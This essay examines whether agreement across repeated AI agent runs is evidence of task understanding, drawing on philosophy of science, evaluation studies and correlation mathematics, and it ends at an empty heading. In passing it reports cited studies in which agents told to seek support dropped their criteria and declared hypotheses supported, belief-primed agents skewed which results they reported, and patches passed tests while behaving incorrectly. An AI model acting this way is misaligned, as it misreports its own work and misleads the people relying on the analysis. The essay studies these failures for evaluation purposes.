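# Agreement Across Independent Agent Runs as Evidence of Task Understanding

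## What agreement between separate runs might mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and responding to their results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The same agent can do well on one attempt and badly on the next, so evaluators often give it the same task several times. A run is one complete attempt, made with no memory of the others. If most runs end at the same result, people tend to take that as a sign that the agent understands the task, and sometimes they are right.

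Suppose an invoicing program's totals are sometimes a cent off. An evaluator runs a coding agent on the problem ten times, each time giving it the program's files, a customer's bug report and a set of tests. All ten runs produce nearly the same patch, and the tests pass. The patch makes the program add up the lines of an invoice before rounding to the cent, instead of rounding each line first.

The ten runs converged, meaning they ended at the same result under a stated rule for what counts as the same. They also had almost the same starting point, with only the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) differing between them. A run's starting point is everything it has before it acts: the task wording, the files, the machine's initial state, the harness, the model and the seed.

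### Four explanations of one patch

The favorable explanation is that the agent in each run worked out what the task requires. It would have read the tax rule in the project's documentation, seen that the law requires rounding only once, on the total, traced the one-cent discrepancy to the line-by-line rounding, and removed that rounding.

But the program may be public, and its maintainers may have fixed this bug years ago. The fix could then be in the model's training data, and a familiar enough bug report would lead the model to recall it. If so, all ten runs would give the same memorized answer.

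Separate runs might also agree because of a search habit, meaning that the model or harness tends to try the same kinds of solution first and stay with them. Perhaps this model moves the rounding to the end whenever an amount of money is off by a cent. That habit produces the right patch here, but it would produce the same patch for a country whose tax office requires every line to be rounded, where the patch would be wrong.

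The fourth possibility is an error in something that every run received. Suppose the customer wrote "please round only at the end", and the test author followed that instruction without checking the tax rule, which requires rounding each line. All ten patches are then wrong, but they pass the tests and the agreement looks as good as before.

These explanations can act together. A run may reach the right file by habit, recall half of the fix and reason out the rest, and a faulty test may then hide a mistake in the part it reasoned out. The explanation may also differ between runs, as six of the ten might recall the fix while four derive it. The evaluator cannot tell the explanations apart by counting similar patches, because ten similar patches would be likely under any of them.

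### Understanding, capability and reliability

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but a working definition is enough for an evaluator: an agent understands a task if its success depends on the features that make a solution correct. In the invoice case, those features are the tax rule and the place where the code breaks it. An agent that understands the task should therefore still succeed when irrelevant details change, such as the wording of the report, the state in which it finds the files, or the route it takes through them. Its answer should also change when the rules change. If the evaluator moves the company to a country that requires each line to be rounded, the agent should submit a different patch.

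The second half of the definition is easy to forget. An agent that always rounds at the end would survive any amount of rewording.

This definition doesn't require the agent to reason as a programmer would or to have an inner life. It also allows for degrees of understanding. For example, an agent may still succeed when someone rewords the report but fail when someone renames the files.

Capability, as distinct from understanding, is whether the agent can do the task at all under stated conditions. An agent that recalls the old fix has repaired the invoices, and the company may not care how. But recall is no evidence that the agent can repair rounding errors in programs it has never seen. An agent can also understand a task and fail at it four times in ten, for instance because its tools keep timing out.

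Agreement between runs is first of all evidence of reliability. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same value, and valid if the value reflects what the measure is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) connects this distinction with earlier work by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who set two criteria for psychological tests. The first, convergent validity, is that different methods of measuring a trait should agree. The second, discriminant validity, is meant on Wimsatt's reading to ensure that the methods do not agree merely because they are insensitive to the trait. Two tests that share a method can correlate because of the method itself.

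Running one agent ten times is much more like using one method ten times than using ten different methods. Some systems use self-consistency decoding, which takes the most common of several answers as the final one. Only experiments can show whether such agreement predicts correct answers.

### Robustness analysis

Population biologists had a similar difficulty with mathematical models in the 1960s. Every model simplifies, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, biologists have what he called a robust theorem: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers now call this practice robustness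 analysis.

Levins was more careful in his examples than in the slogan. One theorem holds that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, so they can live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats and again from a model with a continuous range of them. Because both models worked out the best possible population and ignored genetics, he built a third with an explicit genetic system.

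In his other example, two models agreed on a result that Levins still refused to believe. The first was the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, in which a population x grows at a rate set by r until it reaches a ceiling K. The equation implies that species with a high r have smaller populations on average, and a colleague, Leigh, had found the same in a quite different model of predators and prey. But both models shared an unintended property, which was that a high r also makes an overgrown population crash faster. When Levins added a term −px for outside predation to the logistic equation, the result reversed. The population now settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

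Wimsatt extended the idea from models to measurements, experiments and the senses. He proposed taking several independent ways of reaching a result, looking for what stays the same across them, finding the conditions this depends on, and explaining the cases where it breaks down. The method is appealing partly because independent methods are unlikely to all fail together. If each of n methods fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pⁿ. Ten independent runs that each fail three times in ten would all fail about six times in a million. If a single shared cause produces every failure, all ten fail together three times in ten, and the effective number of runs is one.

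Wimsatt knew that agreement between separate models could be badly misleading. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, by authors both friendly and hostile to the idea, and nearly all of them implied that group selection should hardly ever matter. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection that pulled in the opposite direction. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which on its own weakened group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Wimsatt blamed the modelers' rules of thumb, which are a kind of search habit. He argued that such shortcuts fail systematically, so people who use the same ones go wrong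 in the same direction.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, criticized robustness analysis itself. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, divides their main argument into three cases: the scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, knows that all are false, or does not know. Agreement guarantees a true result only in the first case, but scientists turn to robustness analysis precisely because all their models are idealized. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that Levins's method requires the models to share an assumption, so they cannot be independent. Their agreement may come from what they share, whether or not it is true.

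Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model has a core that the scientist wants to test and a variable part included for convenience, rather than being simply true or false. If the core leads to the result when combined with every admissible variable part, then the core alone implies the result. If the scientist has tried only some variable parts, confidence should depend on how much of the plausible range they cover.

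This answer is a good one, but it weakens the ten patches as evidence of understanding. Only the random seed varied between those runs. The core was everything else, namely the model, harness, bug report, files and tests. The ten runs therefore show that this core leads to this patch whatever the seed, but we can't use them to choose between the four explanations, because all four involve only the core.

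Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, makes a related complaint about arguments that rely on a formal kind of independence, in which two procedures' results are independent given the truth of the claim. By that standard, a scientist could raise support for a claim as high as possible by repeating a barely reliable experiment with a trivial change each time. Hudson finds this absurd, since the repeats may agree because of common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim. He concludes that we should abandon convergence arguments of this kind, along with Levins's. His diagnosis seems right for repeated runs, but his conclusion goes too far if there is some way to choose variations that are not trivial.

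### Choosing the variation

Schupbach offers such a way in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). He agrees with Orzack and Sober that the methods in a typical robustness analysis are not independent, but thinks independence is the wrong requirement. His leading case is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants in case the odd shape of the first was responsible, and powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, in case the cause was a vital force in living matter. The particles still moved. These experiments were alike in nearly every respect, and learning that one was misleading would have cast doubt on the rest. They still counted as evidence because each made a change that should have stopped the motion if a particular rival explanation had been true. Later physicists found that other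 changes did affect the motion, such as changes in particle size or fluid temperature. The eventual explanation, that invisible molecules push the particles about, had to account for those effects too.

Schupbach's condition has two sides. A new test discriminates between a favored explanation H and a rival H′ if H would strongly explain getting the same result again and H′ would strongly explain not getting it. Write E for the earlier results, R for the new one and O for all other explanations. If the explanations exclude one another and the new test does give the same result, the probability of H is multiplied by roughly

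[Pr(H)Pr(E|H) + Pr(H′)Pr(E|H′) + Pr(O)Pr(E|O)] / [Pr(H)Pr(E|H) + Pr(O)Pr(E and R|O)].

The term for H′ has dropped out of the denominator, so the probability of H rises more when H′ was more plausible and fitted the earlier results better.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the invoice case, that understanding has a probability of 0.4, memory 0.4 and all other explanations 0.2, and that each would make ten similar patches certain. Ten such patches then leave the probabilities unchanged, and so would an eleventh run from the same starting point. Now suppose the evaluator rewrites the program so that the old public fix would no longer work, and the agent still repairs it. If success was nearly certain given understanding, nearly impossible given memory, and had an even chance given the other explanations, its overall probability was about 0.5. Observing it therefore doubles the probability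 of understanding to about 0.8. If the other explanations had also made success certain, for example because a search habit works equally well on the rewritten program, the probability of understanding would rise only to about 0.67.

The calculation simplifies the real situation. Schupbach also covers rival explanations that could both be true, but only where accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. That condition fails when memory and reasoning both contributed, so the numbers are then a rough guide at best.

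Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but denies that it covers many cases where scientists compare models. The fact that a disease will die out in the real world does not explain why several computer models show it dying out, unless the models are also fit to detect that outcome, and not by luck. Agent runs can be either kind of case. If the question is about the agent, the runs are experiments on it, and its understanding would explain the patches directly. But a patch's correctness alone does not explain why the agent wrote it in ten runs, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the patch is correct needs a separate reason to think that the agent could tell a right patch from a wrong one.

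This dispute implies that a new run should vary whatever a specific rival explanation depends on. Recall depends on how closely the task resembles something in the training data. A search habit depends on whatever steers the first attempts, such as the available tools or the order in which the harness shows the files. An error caused by shared inputs depends on the bug report, the files or the tests. Before the new run, evaluators should write down what they expect the agent to do if it understands the task, and what they expect if the rival explanation is true instead. If the two expectations are the same, the variation cannot help decide between the explanations, however large it is. Translating the bug report into French, for example, changes every word but may leave a memorized patch as easy to recall as before.

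A variation of this kind rules out one rival explanation at a time, and it cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a paper on the same problem in modeling, argues that agreement can raise confidence in a result step by step without full independence, but that high absolute confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. An evaluator who has ruled out memory has grounds for more confidence than before, but still has to check the habit and the bug report as possible explanations.

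## Deciding what must match for runs to count as agreeing

Before counting agreeing runs, an evaluator needs a rule for when two results are the same. The ten invoice patches were "nearly the same", which could mean that they had the same text, made the program print the same totals, or were written in the same steps. Evaluators can compare runs at four levels: the final answer, the product (such as a patch, program or proof), the route (the sequence of actions), and the internal state of the model as it works. Runs may agree at one level and disagree at another, so it is best to choose the level and the rule before looking at the results.

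### Final answers

Final answers are the easiest outputs to compare, but even when they are numbers, someone must decide which differences count as disagreement. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six language models the same data task, for 480 attempts in all. The models had to combine twelve years of records of government appointments in New Brunswick, identify the reappointments, and use regression to estimate how the reappointment rate varies with the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander defined the agreement rate as the share of runs, in each group of ten with identical settings, that matched the group's most common output. Outputs differed within groups even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choices least random. The estimated slopes formed clusters that differed in size and even in sign, apparently because of small choices about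 sorting records and handling missing names. But most of the slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the runs would mostly count as agreeing if compared by their conclusions rather than their slopes.

The matching rule can make a large difference. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and social policy. When Claude Code had the study's methods but not its code, it reproduced on average fewer than 1% of the coefficients exactly, but it got the direction and statistical significance right for at least 68.6% of them.

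Matching answers can also hide bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists ways for a model to reach a correct answer by unsound steps. In one example, the model computes x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks only for |x|, so two runs can agree on the answer even if one has the wrong x. In another, the model goes through confused steps and then suddenly writes the correct x = 1003. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that assumed the values of a function at three points without justification and still got the right final answer.

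How much a match means also depends on how many answers were possible. Two runs that pick at random from k answers match with probability 1/k, which is one in four for a multiple-choice question with four options and one in a thousand for a whole number from 0 to 999. If both runs pick at random and miss the four-option question, they still match one time in three. Real runs don't pick evenly. If answer i has probability pᵢ, two independent runs match with probability Σpᵢ², so one common mistake can produce many matches even on an open-ended question.

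Test results have only two possible outcomes, pass or fail, so runs can often agree by chance. *Change2Task* (2026) compared pairs of runs on two matched versions of 200 coding tasks, and the outcomes agreed in 88.8% of 2,400 pairs. The agents solved about 41% of the tasks in each version, so unrelated outcomes would have agreed 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.888 − 0.517)/(1 − 0.517), or about 0.77.

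Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all outcomes are the same, so *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used another correction, Gwet's AC1, to compare reviewers who passed most of the analyses they read. If two reviewers each pass 90% of cases at random, they agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Because the choice of correction can change the result this much, evaluators should publish the raw counts next to any corrected figure.

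### Patches and programs

Comparing the text of two programs is simple but often misleading. *CATArena* (2025) describes tournaments in which agents write and then improve programs. For ordinary programming tasks, it measures similarity with CodeBLEU, a score for overlap between pieces of code. Minor refactoring, which tidies code without changing what it does, can lower this score a lot, and even the highest scores rarely passed 60 to 70%. For game-playing programs, it compares the moves that two programs make in the same endgame positions, and some pairs of poker programs matched 100% of the time. Two patches with nearly identical text can also behave differently, since changing one "<" to "≤" may make a patch wrong.

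A better rule is to run both patches on the same inputs and compare what they do, which programmers call differential testing. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built a tool for this, PatchDiff, which finds functions the patches could affect and has a language model write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. They used it on patches that three coding tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' own patch.

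One of these patches was for the mathematics library SymPy, which wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers fixed the check so that it flags only coordinates that are imaginary. The coding tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both patches stop the false error, but the coding tool's also lets users create invalid points.

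Patches that behave differently can both be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the diverging patches by hand and judged only 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that two patches may return different outputs that are both permissible, or may differ only on inputs that the task never specified. It is therefore sensible to count two runs as agreeing if their patches behave the same on the inputs that the task covers. Tests can provide evidence that they do but can't prove it, because tests never cover every input.

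Disagreement is harmless when a task has many right answers. Ten runs might fix the invoices in ten different places in the code, and all ten fixes might work. But if dozens of patches would be correct and all ten runs write the same one, correctness can't explain the choice. The runs must share something else, such as a memory of the public fix or a tendency to edit a certain kind of file.

### Routes

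There are several ways to measure how similar two routes are. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) uses three:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct commands that appear in both runs, divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores order.
- Command-order similarity is 2L/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of commands in the two runs and L is the length of the longest series of commands that both contain in the same order, possibly with others in between.
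- Action-sequence similarity starts by labeling each action by kind, such as exploring or verifying. It is 1 − d/max(n₁, n₂), where d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of labels into the other.

Suppose one run searches the invoicing program's files, reads the documentation, edits the code and runs the tests. Another run does the same but reads the documentation before searching. If each step is one command with its own label, the three measures give 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for this pair.

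Agreement scores also need a baseline. On one task in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, pairs of runs with the same runbook (a written guide to the task) scored 24.6% for similarity in command order and 53.6% for similarity in action sequence. Pairs with different runbooks scored 15.7% and 42.0%. Much of the similarity therefore came from the task itself.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) uses coarser measures, comparing the files that repeated attempts read and their final patches. None of these measures can replace the others, since *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) found that consistency in an agent's step counts, in its commands and in its patches were at most weakly correlated.

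Any of these measures can mislead, because two runs may use different commands to carry out the same idea, or the same commands for different reasons. Researchers who study data analysis therefore often compare decisions, such as which variable to use or which records to drop. This also requires a rule for when two decisions count as the same. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) extracts decisions from the runs' code and reports. It counts differently worded versions of one action as a single option, and groups options that are mutually exclusive answers to the same analytic question.

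### Many AI analysts with the same data

Data analysis is a good test case because each run leaves a record of its methods, estimates and conclusion, and human teams have done the same tasks. In one well-known study, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to Claude Code and Codex, running each 20 times with the same prompt. The methods varied widely. The Claude Code runs fitted 1,058 statistical models in total and the Codex runs 359, compared with 342 for a random sample of 20 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues coded every model on 174 yes-or-no decisions and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair. The median was 0.70 within Codex but only about 0.45 within Claude Code and within the human sample, and no agent's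 model matched a human one on every decision. The agents' estimates were still close to the human ones on most outcomes. In all three groups, most estimates were too close to zero to establish an effect in either direction.

They then changed the prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy hardly moved the average estimate. Another version told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With that prompt, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. But the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Part of the explanation is that 12 of the 20 plans no longer stated what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs then declared the hypothesis supported. Codex went only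 from 3 runs to 5, so the effect is clear for just one agent on one question. It is still a warning about agreement rates, because Claude Code's verdicts had an agreement rate of 90% under both prompts even though the majority conclusion reversed.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found much more conflict. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, using four language models and five framings of the task. One framing called the hypothesis implausible, and another openly encouraged the agent to search for a supporting result. The prompts specified which quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor removed a third of the runs as invalid. The remaining runs still often reached opposite conclusions. In a dataset on television news and political views, valid estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed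 by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical framing and the most confirmation-seeking one.

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies were designed. Alizadeh and colleagues kept the model and prompt fixed within each group of 20 runs and compared distributions of estimates. Bertran and colleagues varied both the model and the framing and checked whether individual runs agreed. Two distributions can look alike while individual runs conflict. Even with the neutral prompt, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs disagreed with the other 18, so 36 of the 190 pairs, or 19%, reached opposite verdicts.

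The studies' results are also more similar than they appear. In both, describing a hypothesis as plausible or giving the agent a belief made little difference, while instructing the agent to look for support could make a large difference.

Miao and colleagues, however, found that a belief alone could shift estimates on the same immigration question. The gap between agents with pro- and anti-immigration prompts was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with those views. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, diverged during the search, and diverged further when the agents chose. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models in a run, which would have hidden any bias in the final choice. An AI check for major errors didn't remove the conflict either, since 86% of the reports passed,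 with no significant difference between the two sides.

Sometimes a single decision accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents study ten years of trading in one stock-market fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. The two groups were answering different questions, and the choice of measure explained 95% of the variance. Agents that made the same choice agreed closely.

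When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, down from 10.7 in the original experiment. Someone who saw only the Codex runs could easily have concluded that the question had one clear answer.

Two runs could match on every decision in a fixed list and still differ on an unlisted one that reverses the result. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the analyses of Bertran and colleagues were not on that study's fixed list.

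### Internal states

Systems with the same outputs can also work differently inside. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, using small neural networks rather than language-model agents. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed to predict the motion of a mass on a spring, then added a pendulum, an orbit and other physical systems.

Each network learned a function that plays the role of energy in physics, and a way to derive the motion from it by combining 172 possible terms. Physicists have two standard functions of this kind. The Hamiltonian is usually kinetic plus potential energy, T + V, and the Lagrangian is T − V. Their equations differ but predict the same motion. Fu and colleagues sorted the networks by whether their functions added or subtracted the two energies. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks resembled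 the Hamiltonian, and on harder systems most switched to the Lagrangian. The strength of individual terms varied greatly with the seed, even among networks that predicted the same system well.

Some of these differences mattered later. One network learned the spring but failed on the pendulum, and another learned both but then failed on the orbit. Fu and colleagues think such networks had probably found wrong theories that happened to fit the earlier systems. No one could have told this from the networks' predictions before the harder task.

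Their short answer to the title's question is nevertheless yes, because the main pattern of activity inside the networks was strongly correlated across seeds. This is weaker evidence than it seems. For the simple systems, the main pattern was mostly the acceleration that the networks were trained to predict, so the correlation adds little beyond the fact that their outputs agreed. The setup also partly explains the shift to the Lagrangian, since the data came in coordinates that prevented the Hamiltonian equations from predicting the harder systems accurately. Researchers face a similar problem when they compare language models' hidden states across runs, since those states may look alike just because the runs had the same prompt.

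### Matching the level to the claim

Evaluators should compare runs at the level the capability claim is about. They should count two results as the same if replacing one with the other would not affect the claim. The table applies this rule to the invoicing program.

| Claim | Level | Two runs agree if |
|---|---|---|
| This invoice comes to €118.42 | Final answer | Their totals are equal to the cent |
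| The agent can fix this bug | Product | Their patched programs give the same totals on every kind of invoice the task covers |
| The agent follows the company's procedure for changing code | Route | They take the required steps in the required order |
| The model uses the same internal mechanism each time | Internal state | The same internal features control the rounding, and altering them changes the totals |

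Testing a claim about understanding usually means comparing what the runs produce across several versions of the task, such as one with a reworded bug report and one with a different tax rule. The steps the runs take and their internal states don't have to match.

Agreement between different methods is usually stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between repeats of one method, provided the methods would go wrong in different ways. Suppose one run works out an invoice by hand from the tax rule, another runs the repaired program, and both get €118.42. A misreading of the code would have affected only the second run, and two unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to give the same total to the cent, though they could easily give the same pass-or-fail result.

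Agreement between runs is evidence that a step is right only if the runs approached that step differently. All 150 agents in the trading study fitted a linear trend, while 58% of the human teams that did a similar task worked with relative changes, which no agent tried. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions encouraged the agents to use a linear trend. Even if the agents used different measures of trading, their agreement could not show whether that was a good choice.

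Each run's answer must also come from its derivation. A model that remembers x = 1003 can write five different derivations that all end there, and their variety then adds no evidence that the model understands the task. An evaluator can check for this by changing a number early in the problem and seeing whether each derivation leads to the new correct answer.

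## Calculating how much agreement is worth

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as agreement, Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate its value. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a result is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after seeing agreement = odds before × Pr(agreement | right) / Pr(agreement | wrong).

Here Pr(agreement | right) is the probability that the runs would agree on this result if it were right. Suppose five runs of the invoicing agent give the same total, and the evaluator had given that total a 50% chance of being right. If the runs would agree on it 50% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is 10, and the probability that it is right rises from 50% to 91%. But if all five runs take the tax rate from a single file that may be out of date, they might be just as likely to agree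 on this total when it is wrong. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

These calculations help judge whether a result is right, but they can't establish whether the agent understands the task, because it could have recalled the right result from memory.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first theorem about the value of agreement in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it covers majority votes on questions with two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent. If each voter is right with the same probability a, if a is above one half, and if the voters err independently, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. For an odd number of runs n, the majority is right with probability

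Σ C(n, j) aʲ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs are right. With a = 0.6, a single run is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 65%, a majority of eleven 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. With a = 0.4 the effect reverses, and a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time.

By Bayes' rule, each run that supports an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a/(1 − a), where a is the run's accuracy, and each run that opposes it divides the odds by the same amount. If runs are 80% accurate, each supporting run multiplies the odds by 4, so ten unanimous runs multiply them by about a million.

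Figures like these assume independence, meaning that learning that one run erred should not change the probability that another did. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated" among human voters. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. In their later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension.

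The same tension appears with repeated runs. Suppose an agent gets each task in the easy half of a pool right 90% of the time and each task in the hard half right 30% of the time. On any one task the runs may well be independent, since only the random seed differs. But on the hard tasks they are right less than half the time, so a majority vote is less accurate than a single run. Over the whole pool the runs are right 60% of the time, which meets Condorcet's competence condition, but they are no longer independent, because one failure suggests that the task is hard and that other runs will fail too.

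### The effective number of runs

The error correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if runs err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for repeated runs of one model, ρ is the variance of the success rate across tasks divided by a(1 − a). In the pool of easy and hard tasks, the variance is 0.09 and a(1 − a) is 0.24, so ρ is about 0.38, even though task difficulty is the only thing connecting the runs.

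With ρ an evaluator can calculate how many independent runs would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive this effective number for repeated runs, following a correction that survey statisticians use because members of one household tend to give similar answers. Score each run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of one run has variance a(1 − a). For the sum of n scores, the n variances add up to na(1 − a), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρa(1 − a). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of runs that are right:

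a(1 − a)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

If the runs were independent, m of them would give a variance of a(1 − a)/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.5, ten runs are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent runs, and no number of runs is worth more than 2.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 runs are worth | 100 runs are worth | Ceiling |
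|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The same formula applies to evaluators who score an agent's work. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates each evaluator's random noise from their bias. If twelve evaluators have biases correlated at 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it shrinks the random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's scores are much steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased, so people may trust them too much.

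Bay and Yearick stress that the effective number is exact only for estimating an average success rate. If ρ = 0.5, running 100 tasks ten times each estimates the agent's average about as precisely as 180 independent runs would. Running 1,000 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs, but all 1,000 count as independent. However, an effective number of 1.8 for ten runs of one task doesn't mean that a vote of those ten is as accurate as a vote of about two.

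The accuracy of a vote depends on how success rates are spread across tasks. Bay and Yearick show that for questions with two possible answers, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of tasks that the agent gets right more than half the time as the number of runs grows. In the pool of easy and hard tasks, this share is 50%, while a single run is right 60% of the time. A vote among very many runs would therefore do worse than a single run, because the extra runs make the wrong answers to the hard tasks more likely to win.

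Other assumptions about the spread also lead to a limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and that these scores are correlated across models. If every model is 80% accurate and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula implies that the error rate levels off at about 12% as more models are added, even if their answers are combined in the best possible way.

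### Three models that nearly always said "Buy"

A set of stock-market calls shows how correlation between agents makes their agreement weaker evidence. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. A call counted as right if the stock moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next trading month.

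On 189 occasions, all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day. The calls were unanimous Buys 97% of the time in calm markets and still 95.6% of the time after the market fell. On the 177 occasions with a known outcome, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were worth 1.03 independent ones. Their average accuracy was 60.1%. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent models with that accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than the average single model.

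The correlation is so high largely because the models made the same prediction. When three models all predict Buy, they are all right or all wrong, depending on how the stock moves. Bayes' rule shows why such agreement is weak evidence. In calm markets the unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, but 53.2% of all stock prices in the data rose over the same kind of period. Models that output Buy every day would agree equally often before rises and before falls, so their agreement would give no evidence about which was coming.

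This is a small sample from one market, and the stocks tend to rise and fall together, so 177 occasions amount to far fewer independent tests. The sample also leaves out days when a model chose to hold, which may have been when the models were least confident.

### When two runs are wrong together

For two runs or models there is an exact formula for the probability that both are wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂,

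Pr(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the formula to study two models that judge whether claims are true. It also gives limits on the probability that both models are wrong. That probability can't be higher than the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. It can't be lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1, or than zero if that is negative.

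If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on questions with two possible answers, their errors can't be perfectly correlated, because one model errs twice as often as the other. The highest possible ρ is about 0.69.

| ρ | Both wrong | They agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 90% | 2.7% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 95% | 5.3% |

Further down the table, the models agree more often, but each agreement is less trustworthy. Choosing the pair with the highest agreement rate would therefore give an evaluator the least trustworthy agreements.

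The formula also shows why looking for a partner with a low ρ may not help much. Suppose the main model is wrong 10% of the time. If the partner is also wrong 10% of the time and ρ = 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. If the partner is wrong 30% of the time and ρ = 0.2, both are wrong on 5.7%. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

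### When wrong runs give the same answer

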